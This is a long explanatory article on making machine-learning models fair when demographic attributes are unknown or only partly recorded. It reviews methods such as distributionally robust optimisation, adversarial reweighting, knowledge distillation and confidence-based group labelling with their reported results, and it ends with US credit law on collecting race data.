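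Rosenblatt and Witter's simpler methods also need A to make decisions. One rescales scores within each group so that both groups have the same average and spread. In the example with averages of 60 and 50, an applicant with an original score of 60 would get 55 if they belonged to a and about 66 if they belonged to b. A lender that didn't know the applicant's group wouldn't know which score to use.

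## Can a model be made fair without knowing anyone's group?

Most ways of making a model fairer, such as rescaling scores within each group, require the demographic attribute A. For developers with no attribute data, researchers have proposed other methods, usually called "fairness without demographics". None of these methods can guarantee demographic parity for whichever attribute turns out to matter.

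### Why nobody can guarantee demographic parity for an unknown attribute

Suppose a lender approves 500 of 1,000 applicants. If A could be anything, the 500 approved applicants might all belong to group a and the 500 refused ones to group b, a gap of 100 points. The same is possible for every rule that approves some people and refuses others. Only a rule that treats everyone alike, such as approving everybody or holding a lottery with equal odds, is safe.

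Knowing the size of the groups doesn't help much. If b made up a fifth of the applicants, all 200 of its members could still be among the refused. The lender would then have approved 500 of the 800 members of a and none of b, a gap of 62.5 percentage points.

Equal opportunity and equalized odds allow one more exception, because a perfect predictor satisfies both however the groups are defined. An imperfect predictor can still fail completely. The lender in the first section refuses 195 of the 650 applicants who would repay. If those 195 were all the qualified members of some group, the equal opportunity gap for that group would be 100 percentage points.

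Race and sex are related to income, address and occupation in ways that people partly understand. A method that relies on those relationships makes an assumption about the demographic attribute A. Without such an assumption, a method has to aim for something other than parity.

### Protecting the worst-off group instead

Most of these methods change the goal. They borrow from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities should work to the benefit of the least advantaged. In machine learning, this usually means choosing the model that minimises

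max over groups g of E[loss | A = g]

The loss measures how bad a prediction is. It might be 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, or a graded penalty that is largest for confident mistakes.

A developer can pursue this goal without A because no group can do worse than the worst-served people in the population. If a model is wrong about 10% of people, a group that makes up 20% of the population can't have an error rate above 50%.

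Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji (2024), in *A Survey on Fairness Without Demographics*, consider the goal especially suitable for medicine, where making a model worse for some patients to achieve parity would be unacceptable. It suits lending less well, because the group with the highest error rate may not be the one with the lowest approval rate. The lender in the first section misjudges 140 of the 500 people in group a (28%) and 100 of the 500 in group b (20%), so group a is worst off by this standard even though it has the higher approval rate. If the lender corrected every error in a and changed nothing in b, the approval rates would be 80% and 40%, and the demographic parity gap would double from 20 points to 40.

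### Distributionally robust optimisation

In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) considered services such as speech recognition, where a model trained to minimise average loss can perform poorly on a minority accent. Speakers with that accent then stop using the service, so the next version is trained on less of their data and serves them even worse. In a simulation with two groups of equal size and similar initial accuracy, repeated retraining drove away almost everyone in one group within 500 rounds.

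Their remedy, distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), trains the model for the worst population that is reasonably close to the real one. Let P be the distribution of people in the data and Q a reweighted version of it. DRO minimises

robust loss = max over Q of E_Q[loss], subject to E_P[(Q/P − 1)²] ≤ r

Q/P is the weight that Q gives to each kind of person. The constraint limits the chi-square divergence, which measures how far the weights are from 1.

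The developer only has to choose m, the share of the population in the smallest group to be protected, and set r = (1/m − 1)². If m is 20%, averaging the loss over one group of that size is the same as counting its members five times and everyone else zero times. If no one outside the group resembles its members, the divergence of this reweighted distribution Q is 0.2 × (5 − 1)² + 0.8 × (0 − 1)² = 4, and it is smaller if the groups overlap. The limit r is 16, so Q is among the distributions DRO considers. The average loss of any group of at least this size therefore can't exceed the robust loss, whoever its members are.

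In practice the developer trains the model to minimise

E_P[max(0, loss − η)²]

where η is a cut-off. People whose loss is below η have no influence on training, and those far above it have a great deal.

The guarantee is an upper limit on each group's loss, and the limit may be high. It is close to the worst group's true loss when people within each group have similar losses. It is loose when a group that does well on average contains a few people with very large losses, because DRO then concentrates on those few.

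Hashimoto and colleagues tested DRO on a system that suggests the next word as people type. They trained it on 366,361 tweets in African-American and standard American English, in varying proportions, and asked online workers to retype tweets in one dialect or the other. They used 1,000 responses to simulate how the user base would change. DRO raised median satisfaction among users of the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and raised the share who would keep using the system from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for the other users.

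Hashimoto and colleagues themselves call DRO "unsuitable for high-stakes fairness applications" such as loans, criminality and admissions, because the people it protects may not match any group known to suffer discrimination. DRO also can't distinguish a neglected minority from bad data. If a clerk records some repaid loans as defaults, an accurate model will have a large loss on those records, and DRO will push it to reproduce the clerk's mistakes.

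### Adversarially reweighted learning

Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, tried to avoid this problem by giving extra weight only to errors that form a pattern. Their method (ARL) trains two models together:

1. The learner predicts Y from X.
2. The adversary receives X and Y and gives each person a score f between 0 and 1. It is trained to give high scores where the learner's loss is high.
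3. The scores become weights. With n people in the data, person i's weight is 1 + n·fᵢ / Σfⱼ.
4. The learner trains again to reduce the weighted loss, and the two models keep taking turns.

If four people have scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, their weights are 1.33, 1.33, 1.33 and 4. Everyone's weight is always at least 1, whereas DRO can give some people a weight of zero.

If the lender refuses many people in the low-income area who would repay, the adversary can use address and outcome to identify them and raise their weights. Random clerical errors form no such pattern. The method works only if the adversary is too simple to memorise individuals, and a linear adversary did best on the small datasets Lahoti and colleagues used.

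They measured success by AUC, the chance that a random person with Y = 1 gets a higher score than a random person with Y = 0. The table gives the AUC for the worst-off group by race and sex. The DRO figures are for the better of two settings.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | DRO | ARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| LSAC (law school) | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

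Adversarially reweighted learning (ARL) beat distributionally robust optimization (DRO) on every dataset, but its gains over ordinary training were small. On COMPAS, ARL did worse than ordinary training, and the loss was twice the size of its gain on LSAC, though Lahoti and colleagues describe the COMPAS result as no notable difference.

They explain the pattern by how well X and Y reveal the group. A linear model could guess race with 90% accuracy on Adult and 94% on LSAC, but only 61% on COMPAS. However, about 86% of the people in Adult are white, so always guessing white would be right about 86% of the time. ARL also gave high weights to Adult's high earners, including those the learner already classified correctly, so part of the improvement may come from giving more weight to a rare outcome rather than from finding a neglected group.

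In another test, Lahoti and colleagues randomly flipped a growing share of the outcomes in Adult's training data. Both methods got worse, and they performed about equally until the share of wrong outcomes passed 20%, the minimum group size chosen for DRO. Beyond that point, DRO got sharply worse.

ARL has no guarantee like DRO's. Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge that they can make no claim about a group if X and Y contain no information about it. They also compared ARL with MinDiff, a method that uses A to shrink gaps in error rates. MinDiff shrank the gaps, but its worst-off group on Adult had an AUC of only 0.835, so closing a gap does not necessarily help the worst-off group.

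### How small a group can a model protect?

DRO's guarantee sounds most useful for small minorities, but for them it quickly becomes worthless. Martinez, Bertran and colleagues (2021), in *Blind Pareto Fairness and Subgroup Robustness*, prove that for two standard losses there is a critical group size:

critical share = 2 × E[min{P(Y = 1 | X), P(Y = 0 | X)}]

The expectation is the error rate of the best possible classifier. If that rate is 15%, we can form a group from the 15% of people whom the classifier gets wrong and an equal number of people with the same features whom it gets right. This group makes up 30% of the population, and within it both outcomes are equally likely whatever a person's features. A model that has to protect every possible group of that size or smaller can do no better than predict 50% for everyone, which again amounts to the lottery.

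On the Adult dataset, the critical share is about 30%, but Black people make up only 9.6% of the data and Asian and Pacific Islander people 2.9%. Setting the minimum group size low enough to cover them produces a nearly useless model. ARL has no explicit minimum size, but when Martinez and colleagues gave it a much more powerful adversary, its predictions mostly drifted towards the same uniform prediction.

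Their own method, Blind Pareto Fairness, also lets the developer choose a minimum group size. In each round it shifts weight towards people with high losses and retrains the model. Unlike DRO, it always keeps some weight on everyone else, to avoid harming them needlessly. For the same loss in the worst group, it served the remaining people better than DRO did.

Martinez and colleagues also report who ended up in the worst group on the Adult dataset. With the minimum group size set at 15%, Black people made up 5.6% of that group, less than their share of the dataset. High earners made up 51% of the group, compared with 24% of the dataset. The method protected mostly white people whose incomes were hard to predict.

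Accuracy by race is no better as a guide to disadvantage. With the minimum at 40%, the model's predictions were correct for 88.0% of Black people and 80.2% of white people. But few Black people in Adult have high incomes, so predicting a low income for every one of them would also be correct about 88% of the time. A lending model that did this would refuse every Black applicant.

### Using features related to the attribute

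Other methods still try to close gaps, but make an assumption about A instead. The causal stand-in of Grari and colleagues is one example. A simpler approach is to choose features that are probably related to A and weaken their influence. In the Adult dataset, for example, marital status and relationship to the head of household are related to sex.

Deleting such features costs accuracy, because they also help to predict Y. FairRF, a method that Kenfack and colleagues describe in their survey, keeps them and minimises

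prediction loss + η·Σ λⱼ·corr(Xⱼ, Ŷ) + β·Σ λⱼ²

Here corr is the strength of the correlation between a related feature and the prediction. The weights λⱼ can't be negative and must add up to 1, while the developer chooses η and β. Training picks weights that make the total small, so it favours features that already correlate little with the prediction, which may not be the ones most closely related to A. The β term limits this by spreading the weights out.

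Developers can also let an algorithm choose the features or the groups. One method in the survey looks for features that divide people in two and strongly predict Y. In the Adult dataset, it selects marital status and relationship. Another method sorts people into clusters and adds artificial examples of the rarer outcome in each. Kenfack and colleagues caution that clustering helps only if the clusters correspond to the real groups.

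A recent example comes from Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information*. They worked with photographs of faces that have 40 yes-or-no labels each, such as "big nose" or "wearing necktie", and hid the labels for sex and youth during training. Their method has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary model to predict one label.
2. Find the other label across which the model's accuracy differs most, and if desired a second one that is statistically independent of it.
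3. Combine these with the target label, giving four or eight classes, and train a network to keep the classes apart.
4. Add final layers that predict the target label alone.

The hope is that a label that exposes uneven accuracy is also related to sex or age. On the CelebA dataset, the ordinary model for detecting neckties correctly classified 82.0% of men and 99.9% of women. Training with two helper labels raised the figure for men to 91.5% and left the figure for women unchanged, about as good as using sex itself in the same training. On a smaller dataset, LFWA, the method's accuracy gap between the sexes averaged 7.4 points across all labels, compared with 9.4 for ARL.

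How many helper labels to use depends on how strongly each one correlates with the missing attribute, which the developer doesn't know. For neckties, the second label correlated more strongly with sex than the first (0.42 against 0.19), and adding it helped. For sideburns, the second label correlated much less strongly than the first (0.02 against 0.79), and adding it made things worse.

Majumdar and colleagues measured bias with a new formula that reduces to the difference in accuracy between two groups. Their example, a model that detects a fringe ("bangs") in LFWA photographs, shows how much this measure can differ from the group criteria.

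| Gap between men and women | Ordinary model | New method, two helper labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10.7 points | 0.1 points |
| Equal opportunity | 0 | 12.9 |
| Demographic parity | 0 | 9.9 |

The ordinary model predicted "no bangs" for everyone, so it satisfied both group criteria perfectly. Majumdar and colleagues are right to call it useless, and the new model is better. But someone who needs demographic parity cannot tell from the accuracy gap whether the new model satisfies it.

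### Do these methods close gaps between real groups?

The original tests of DRO, ARL and Blind Pareto Fairness didn't measure demographic parity or equalized odds. Chai, Jang and Wang (2022) measured them when testing their own method in *Fairness without Demographics through Knowledge Distillation*.

Knowledge distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". Chai and colleagues first let the teacher overfit the training data. The student then learns from a mixture of the true outcome and the teacher's softer prediction, which might be 0.8 where the true outcome is 1. They calculate that this gives less weight to people the student gets wrong and more to borderline people it gets right, which is almost the reverse of what DRO does.

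The researchers tested every method on COMPAS, CelebA and a newer version of Adult, without using the demographic attribute as an input to any of them. Each table cell gives the demographic parity gap, then the equalized odds gap, in percentage points.

| Dataset and hidden attribute | Ordinary student | DRO | ARL | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 23.3, 38.3 | 21.4, 30.4 | 21.4, 29.5 | 19.5, 21.3 |
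| COMPAS, sex | 19.2, 20.3 | 19.6, 18.8 | 18.9, 19.1 | 16.6, 14.3 |
| Adult, race | 12.3, 14.4 | 12.3, 13.7 | 12.3, 14.0 | 10.6, 10.3 |
| Adult, sex | 17.6, 18.8 | 17.2, 17.6 | 16.6, 16.5 | 15.6, 12.2 |
| CelebA (attractiveness), sex | 18.6, 26.4 | 17.3, 23.3 | 17.2, 21.4 | 15.3, 11.4 |
| CelebA (sex), age | 16.7, 17.3 | 16.7, 16.5 | 16.2, 15.5 | 12.2, 10.1 |

DRO and ARL never reduced the parity gap by more than 2 points, which is within the variation between runs. Chai and colleagues conclude that neither improves fairness notably. That seems too harsh for equalized odds on COMPAS, where the gap by race fell by 8 or 9 points. Both methods also lowered accuracy, most of all in the last row, where DRO was right 74% of the time and the ordinary student 90%.

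Distillation cut the equalized odds gap by 4 to 17 points and lost little accuracy. It had less effect on demographic parity, where gaps of 11 to 20 points remained. FairRF, tested only on COMPAS and Adult, ranked between distillation and the other two on most measures.

Chai and colleagues also state a theorem that the student's training loss is an upper bound on its equalized odds gap. If the loss is an average over everyone, it can't bound the gap for a small group. A model that misclassifies only five people in 1,000 can have a tiny average loss, but if those five are the only qualified members of b, the gap is 100 points. Distillation's success with race and sex on three datasets therefore doesn't guarantee that it will work for another attribute or lender.

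Later surveys are also sceptical of the worst-off-group methods. Kenfack and colleagues point out that these methods don't aim to close gaps between groups. They warn that if an algorithm forms its "least advantaged" group mostly from people it has misclassified, helping that group may do nothing for people who are actually disadvantaged. Wang and colleagues repeat the warning and add that protecting too many groups at once can seriously damage performance. They also define the Rawlsian goal differently, as making the groups' average benefits as equal as possible. A model can achieve that by serving every group equally badly, which would not satisfy the original goal.

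Even when the aim is only to help the worst-off group, working without group labels is less effective. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) describes a correction that needs no group labels and no retraining; it is applied to a trained model as it makes predictions. On CelebA, it raised accuracy in the worst-off group from 43.4% to 53.8%. Three earlier methods that retrain the model and use group labels reached 81% to 89%. Two of them used group labels only for a validation set, which is separate from the main training set.

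A developer with no group labels also can't check whether the resulting model is fair. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) removes hidden concepts from the text of user profiles. It evaluates the method partly by display name and country, which it cautions are only proxies for identity. Every experiment in this section that reports a gap by race or sex used group labels that somebody had recorded or estimated and then withheld from training.

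## Can a model be made fair when only some people's groups are known?

A lender that has A on file for some of its applicants can aim for demographic parity or equal opportunity between real groups, instead of protecting groups it can't identify. Training for fairness usually means solving a problem of this form:

minimise prediction loss, subject to |gap| ≤ α

Here α is the largest gap the developer will accept. Some methods instead add the gap to the loss as a penalty. The prediction loss depends only on X and Y, so the developer can compute it using everyone in the training data, but computing the gap also requires A. For the gap, the developer can use only the people whose group is recorded, guess everyone else's group, keep only the guesses that seem reliable, or use group probabilities instead of guesses.

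### Enforcing fairness only on people whose group is known

The crudest approach is to discard everyone whose A is missing and train on the rest. Jung, Chun and Moon (2021), in *Learning Fair Classifiers with Partially Annotated Group Labels*, tested this on UTKFace, a set of face photographs, with group labels for only 10% of the images. An existing fairness method trained on the labelled images alone produced a less fair model than ordinary training on all the images.

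It makes more sense to use everyone for the prediction loss and only the recorded people for the gap between groups. But a small sample then determines whether the model counts as fair. Suppose 1,500 people chosen at random have A on record and 14% of them belong to group b. For any one model, the measured gap has a margin of error of up to 7 points, so a model with a 4-point gap in the sample could have a true gap of 10 points. Training makes this worse, because the algorithm compares many candidate models and tends to pick one whose gap happens to be small in that sample.

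Shah, Shen and colleagues (2023) demonstrate the problem on the Adult income data in *Group Fairness with Uncertainty in Sensitive Attributes*. When they knew everyone's sensitive attribute, they could reach a wide range of fairness levels by tightening the fairness constraint. When they knew it only for a random sample of less than 1% of people, unfairness never fell below a certain level, however strict the constraint.

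When more group labels are available, fairness declines gradually as they are removed. Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRSPLIT*, trained models to predict whether a photograph in the CelebA dataset has the label "attractive", with sex as the sensitive attribute. Their method, FairSplit, divides the numbers a neural network uses to summarise each photograph into two sets, makes one set as unrelated to sex as it can, and predicts from that set alone. They removed sex labels at random from the training data. Photographs without a sex label still counted towards the prediction loss but not the fairness terms.

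| Sex labels removed | Demographic parity gap | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3 points | 80.4 |
| 10% | 21.8 | 81.0 |
| 30% | 28.0 | 81.4 |
| 50% | 36.7 | 83.3 |
| 70% | 46.5 | 84.4 |
| No fairness training | 52.8 | 84.5 |

The gap is the difference between women and men in how often the model predicts "attractive". Average precision measures how well the model ranks the photographs, and higher is better. With half the labels, FairSplit reduced the gap about half as much as it did with all of them, and with 30% it reduced the gap less than a fifth as much.

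These figures probably overstate how much fairness a developer must give up when labels are missing. Shkabrii and colleagues kept all of FairSplit's settings fixed, so as labels disappeared, the fairness terms covered fewer photographs while the prediction loss still covered all of them. The rise in average precision suggests that training was becoming more like ordinary training. A developer could compensate by giving the fairness terms more weight. CelebA has about 200,000 photographs, so 30% of the labels should still be plenty for measuring a gap.

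### Filling in the missing groups

If group labels are scarce, a developer can train a classifier on people whose group is recorded and use it to guess everyone else's. But a wrong label can do more damage than a missing one. When Shkabrii and colleagues flipped 10% of the sex labels at random, the gap was 28.3 points, about the same as when they removed 30% of the labels. When they flipped 30%, the gap was 53.1 points, no better than without fairness training.

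One likely reason is that FairSplit penalises a squared measure of dependence. If 30% of the sex labels are wrong at random, the apparent relationship between the model's predictions and sex shrinks to about 40% of its true strength, and the squared measure shrinks to about 16%. The same penalty then has much less effect.

Shkabrii and colleagues found that a simple linear classifier could identify sex on CelebA with about 98% accuracy from the features of a large pretrained vision model. A lender guessing race from surnames and addresses would be much less accurate.

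A model can satisfy a fairness constraint on guessed groups and still violate it on the true ones. Suppose the lender has 100 applicants in each of two neighbourhoods, and group a makes up 70% of the high-income area and 30% of the low-income one. The developer labels everyone in the high-income area a and everyone in the low-income area b, then trains a model to have no gap between the two labelled groups.

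| Decisions | High income: approved in a, b | Low income: approved in a, b | Gap, guessed groups | Gap, true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49, 24 | 6, 21 | 46 points | 10 points |
| After training, worst case | 49, 1 | 29, 21 | 0 | 56 |

To close the guessed gap while keeping 100 approvals overall, the model has to move 23 approvals from the high-income area to the low-income one. The constraint doesn't determine who within each area gains or loses approval. In the worst case, the model takes all 23 approvals from members of b and gives them to members of a. If it chose people at random within each area, the true gap would be about 6 points in favour of b, closer to zero than before. The result depends on the model's other features. For example, if members of b in the high-income area have the weakest credit histories there, they will be the first to lose approval.

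### When a correction with wrong labels still helps

Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, worked out when wrong group labels can make a fairness correction counterproductive. They studied Hardt and colleagues' equalized-odds correction, which replaces each existing yes-or-no decision with a lottery. The lottery uses four approval probabilities, one for each combination of group and original decision. The developer chooses the probabilities that give the most accurate decisions while satisfying equalized odds in past data. They assume that some group labels in the past data are wrong but that the lender knows every new applicant's true group.

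Awasthi and colleagues prove that the correction can't increase the gap among people who qualify or the gap among people who don't if two conditions hold at each value of Y:

- Among people of the same true group, errors in the group label are unrelated to the original decision.
- The two groups' error rates add up to no more than 100%, and neither is 100%.

The second condition is easy to meet, since it holds whenever fewer than half the labels in each group are wrong. If the groups are equally large at each value of Y and a share γ of labels is wrong at random, solving the equations shows that the remaining gap is at most 2γ times the original one. With 30% of labels wrong, a 10-point gap falls to 6 points or less. Random errors at the same rate wiped out FairSplit's gains, but FairSplit trades off the apparent dependence against accuracy, while the correction removes whatever gap appears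 in the data, however small.

The first condition is much harder to satisfy. Awasthi and colleagues think it plausible when a lender guesses race from surname and judges creditworthiness from income. It probably fails when the lender guesses race from surname and address together, because people from minorities who are mistaken for white are probably more likely than the rest of their group to get a loan. Awasthi and colleagues show that the correction can make decisions less fair if the first condition is even moderately violated, or the second even minimally. They advise against using it if either condition is likely to fail.

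*Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty*, a 2025 article from Georgetown University, covers more methods, six in all, including reweighting the training data, adversarial training and separate cut-offs for each group. The researchers simulated guesses of people's groups at 11 levels of accuracy, from 0% to 100%, for the COMPAS reoffending data and 30,000 credit card clients. They either spread the errors evenly or concentrated them in one group, and they measured fairness on the true groups. Methods that need A at decision time used the guesses there too.

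When the guesses about people's groups were reasonably accurate, the models were fairer than the best ordinary model and about as accurate. The most robust method was the disparate impact remover, which adjusts each feature until its distribution is the same in every group.

The simulated errors varied by group but were otherwise random, so among people of the same group they were unrelated to the original decisions, which is the favourable case. In a third test, the researchers used real gender-guessing models, whose errors are not random, to predict the party of 736 politicians from their tweets. The results were similar, but the test set had only about 150 people. The article also cites Ghosh and colleagues (2021), who studied ranking algorithms and concluded more cautiously that guessed groups are worth using only if they are very accurate.

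### Using only the confident guesses

A developer can also discard the guesses most likely to be wrong. Jung and colleagues do this with a method called CGL (Confidence-based Group Label assignment):

1. Split the recorded people into two parts and train a classifier on one part to guess A from X.
2. Use the other part to find the confidence level that best separates right guesses from wrong ones.
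3. Give each unrecorded person the guessed group if the classifier's confidence exceeds that level. Otherwise, draw a group at random, in proportion to how common each group is among recorded people with the same Y.
4. Train the model with any existing fairness method, treating the assigned groups as real.

Random labels are useful because most fairness methods require a group for everyone. Jung and colleagues prove that assigning groups at random in this way is equivalent to leaving people whose groups are unknown out of the fairness criterion. On average, the people randomly assigned to group a are the same as those assigned to group b, so they add nothing to the difference between the groups.

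They also prove that, for people whose group is uncertain enough, a random label distorts the gap less than the most likely label does. Suppose the groups are equally large and someone has a 60% probability of belonging to group a. They should count 0.6 toward group a and 0.4 toward group b, a difference of 0.2. The most likely label makes the difference 1, and a random label makes it 0 on average, which is closer to 0.2. When the groups are equally large, random labels are better for anyone whose most likely group has a probability below 75%.

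Random group labels shrink the measured gap between groups. If half the people have random labels and the gap among the other half is 10 points, the gap over everyone is 5. A developer who sets a fixed limit on the gap therefore has to set that limit lower.

On UTKFace with 10% of groups recorded, CGL raised accuracy by 8.2 points and cut the fairness gap by 8.75 points, compared with applying the same fairness method to only the images with recorded groups. (Jung and colleagues call their criterion equal opportunity, but they require it at every value of Y, which for a yes-or-no outcome is equalized odds.) This comparison favors CGL because the alternative discards 90% of the photographs. In a more informative test, Jung and colleagues started with the full UTKFace training set, with every group recorded, and added photographs without group labels from another source. Accuracy rose by 0.9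 points and the gap fell by 5.5 points.

*Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime* (Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji, 2023) leaves people out of the fairness constraint when their group is too uncertain. Its method, FairDSR, first trains a neural network to guess each person's group, A. It measures the uncertainty of each guess by repeating it with random parts of the network switched off and checking how much the answers vary. These measurements can fluctuate during training, so FairDSR takes them from a second network, whose weights are a running average of the first one's. Training also pushes the first network to agree with the second wherever uncertainty is low. FairDSR then trains a separate model to predict Y, applying the constraint only to people whose guessed group has an uncertainty below a set limit.

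On five datasets, FairDSR gave a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy than filling in everyone's group. On most of them, it also beat training with everyone's true group. Kenfack and colleagues also found that a model trained only on people with uncertain groups, without a fairness constraint, tended to be fairer. They argue that a model can't easily discriminate against people whose group is hard to infer.

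A short calculation supports this argument. Let v = P(A = a | X), the probability of belonging to a given every feature the model uses. A model that doesn't receive A has to treat people with the same X alike, so

gap = Cov(Ŷ, v) / [P(A = a) · P(A = b)]

People whose v equals a's overall share of the population therefore contribute nothing to the gap. But they are not always the people whose group is most uncertain. If b makes up a tenth of the population, someone with a 50% probability of belonging to b has the most uncertain membership possible, yet is five times as likely as average to belong to b. Leaving such people out discards much of the evidence about a small minority.

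FairDSR can achieve a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than using the true groups because it applies the fairness constraint to fewer people, which leaves the model freer to predict accurately. However, this doesn't guarantee that the fairness gap over the whole population stays within the limit.

### Carrying the uncertainty into the constraint

The formula also suggests that it is better to keep people whose group is uncertain and apply the weighted estimator, with v as the probability. If v is correct and takes account of every feature the model uses, the estimated demographic parity gap is exact. Probabilities from a few proxies are not enough. In the two-neighbourhood example, probabilities based only on neighbourhood would also give an estimated gap of zero after training, because the model approves half the applicants in each area.

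Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Risks for Group-Conditionally Missing Demographics*, use probabilities of group membership to train a fairer model. Their method draws a possible group for each unrecorded person, computes the fairness gap, repeats this many times and penalises the average gap during training. It works for any fairness measure that a developer could compute with complete data. By their formula, about 740 draws are enough to come within 5 points of the exact average with 95% confidence. Even the exact average can misstate the true gap if the probabilities are inaccurate.

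Jiang and colleagues train one neural network to estimate both a person's group, A, and the outcome, Y, since the same features of a photograph or record may help with both. Training could then lower the unfairness penalty by changing the estimates of A instead of the estimates of Y. To prevent this, Jiang and colleagues treat the estimated groups as fixed whenever training adjusts the network to reduce unfairness.

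Their method also allows recording rates to differ by group. It treats a blank as a separate answer and estimates how often members of each group leave one. In the earlier example, where A is recorded for 90% of a and 50% of b, the blanks belong to 50 members of a and 250 of b, so a blank alone implies an 83% chance of belonging to b. A classifier trained only on the recorded people, 64% of whom belong to a, would start by assuming that a person with a blank is more likely to belong to a.

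If recording depends only on group, the lender can learn these rates from incomplete data by finding the mix of a and b that best matches the features of the unrecorded people. This fails if recording also depends on the decision. Jiang and colleagues report that their method balances accuracy and fairness better than earlier methods on image and tabular data.

A small sample of recorded people creates a different uncertainty, which Shah and colleagues address with an algorithm called Bootstrap-S. It draws S random subsamples of the recorded people and requires the model to stay within the limit in every one. If the limit is 10 points and a model's gap varies by up to 6 points either way between subsamples, its average gap has to be 4 points or less. Models trained with Bootstrap-S were about as fair as models trained with everyone's A, and their predictions remained accurate. Shah and colleagues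 also prove that, for normally distributed data with randomly missing attributes, a similar safeguard sometimes does not reduce accuracy.

### The Florida voter experiment

Elzayn and colleagues combine race probabilities based on everyone's names and addresses with the true race of a few people. They train the model to satisfy the covariance conditions that make the linear estimate an upper limit on the true gap. Their algorithm minimises prediction loss while keeping the linear estimate, calculated over everyone, below a limit α and both covariances positive among people whose race is recorded. It then repeats the search with all the signs reversed and keeps the more accurate model.

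They tested this on 150,000 Florida voters, with true race known for a random 1,500. The model predicted who voted in 2016 from features such as age, income and home value. They tried limits of 4, 6, 8 and 10 points on each of three gaps: demographic parity, equal opportunity, and the gap among people who did not vote. They ran each of these 12 settings ten times. They then repeated the experiment on COMPAS with different limits and a tenth of the data labelled.

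| Method | Limit met, Florida | Limit met, COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Elzayn and colleagues | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Training on labelled people only | 0 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Everyone for prediction, labelled people for fairness | 0 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Guarding against errors in guessed groups | 1 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The third method adapts one by Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020). The fourth, by Wang and others (2020), extends the bounds of Kallus and colleagues to training. Its code doesn't handle demographic parity, so it could meet the limit in at most eight cases. It did much better on COMPAS, but lost much accuracy for one of the gaps.

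"Met" here means that the average gap over the ten runs was within the limit on new data. Individual runs were less reliable, with the covariance conditions holding among the labelled people in about 81% of runs and the linear estimate falling within the limit on the training data in 75%. The comparison also depends on how Elzayn and colleagues adapted the rival methods. Mozannar and colleagues had only sketched the version used here, so Elzayn and colleagues wrote the code and guessed one quantity in its guarantee.

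Their method's accuracy was usually within 2 points of that of a model trained with everyone's true race, except at some of the strictest limits. Training on thresholded guesses always left a larger gap. With small neural networks instead of logistic regression, the method met its limits less often but still reduced gaps more than every alternative they tested except training with everyone's true race.

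### What random deletion hides

In the experiments by Elzayn, Shah, Shkabrii and their colleagues, the people whose group was missing were chosen at random, so those whose group was recorded were a small but representative sample of everyone. In practice, this information is often missing for a reason, such as a lender not asking for it or a refused applicant seeing no reason to reply.

The lender discussed earlier under-records refused members of b, so a true gap of 20 points looks like 2.9. If a developer used those records to train a new model with a 5-point limit on the gap, a model that copied the lender's past decisions would meet the limit. Enforcing equal opportunity would harm members of b, because the records falsely show b at an advantage among qualified applicants, so training would push the model to favour a.

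Bootstrap-S wouldn't help, since every subsample has the same bias. Filling in the missing groups could spread the error to everyone, because the classifier would learn from records that include too few members of b who were refused. The method of Elzayn and colleagues would also be at risk, since this pattern of replies can reverse the sign of a covariance.

When Goel and colleagues deleted data selectively, one fairness method's gap on the Adult data more than tripled. But they removed whole records, including X and Y, so their result doesn't show how much damage selectively removing only A would do. To measure that, a researcher could repeat the FairSplit experiment, removing the same number of sex labels but taking them mostly from women without the "attractive" label.

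## Can the attribute be collected without giving it to the decision-maker?

Asking everyone for their group would avoid having to guess it or train on a skewed sample, but the law often restricts asking, and applicants have reason to worry about a lender or employer that knows their race while deciding about them. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to leave the sensitive attribute with someone else and give the decision-maker only the results for each group.

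### American credit law

American lenders must ask mortgage applicants for their race but generally may not ask applicants for other consumer credit. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that in many fields the law forbids only asking for the attribute. A company that gets it some other way may still use it to test for discrimination, which is one reason so many companies guess it.

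Small-business loans fall under a third arrangement. Section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires lenders to collect data on applications from small, women-owned and minority-owned businesses, including the race and sex of their main owners. Applicants may refuse to answer, and where feasible the lender must keep the answers from the staff who decide on the loan. The CFPB issued a new version of the rule that took effect on 30 June 2026, but lenders don't have to comply until 1 January 2028. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) notes that the new version covers less than the 2023 version.

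A second rule changed what a measured gap means in law. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), used to contain an "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for disparate impact, meaning a practice that disadvantaged a group even if nobody intended it. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the test from 21 July 2026. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, the agency had never before taken the position that ECOA excludes disparate-impact claims. It adopted the rule as proposed after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.

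The rule otherwise covers only statements that discourage people from applying and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, so it doesn't change the ban on asking about race. But it weakens the lender's reason to measure gaps between groups. Such gaps are the natural evidence of disparate impact, and on the CFPB's new reading an unintended gap doesn't violate ECOA.

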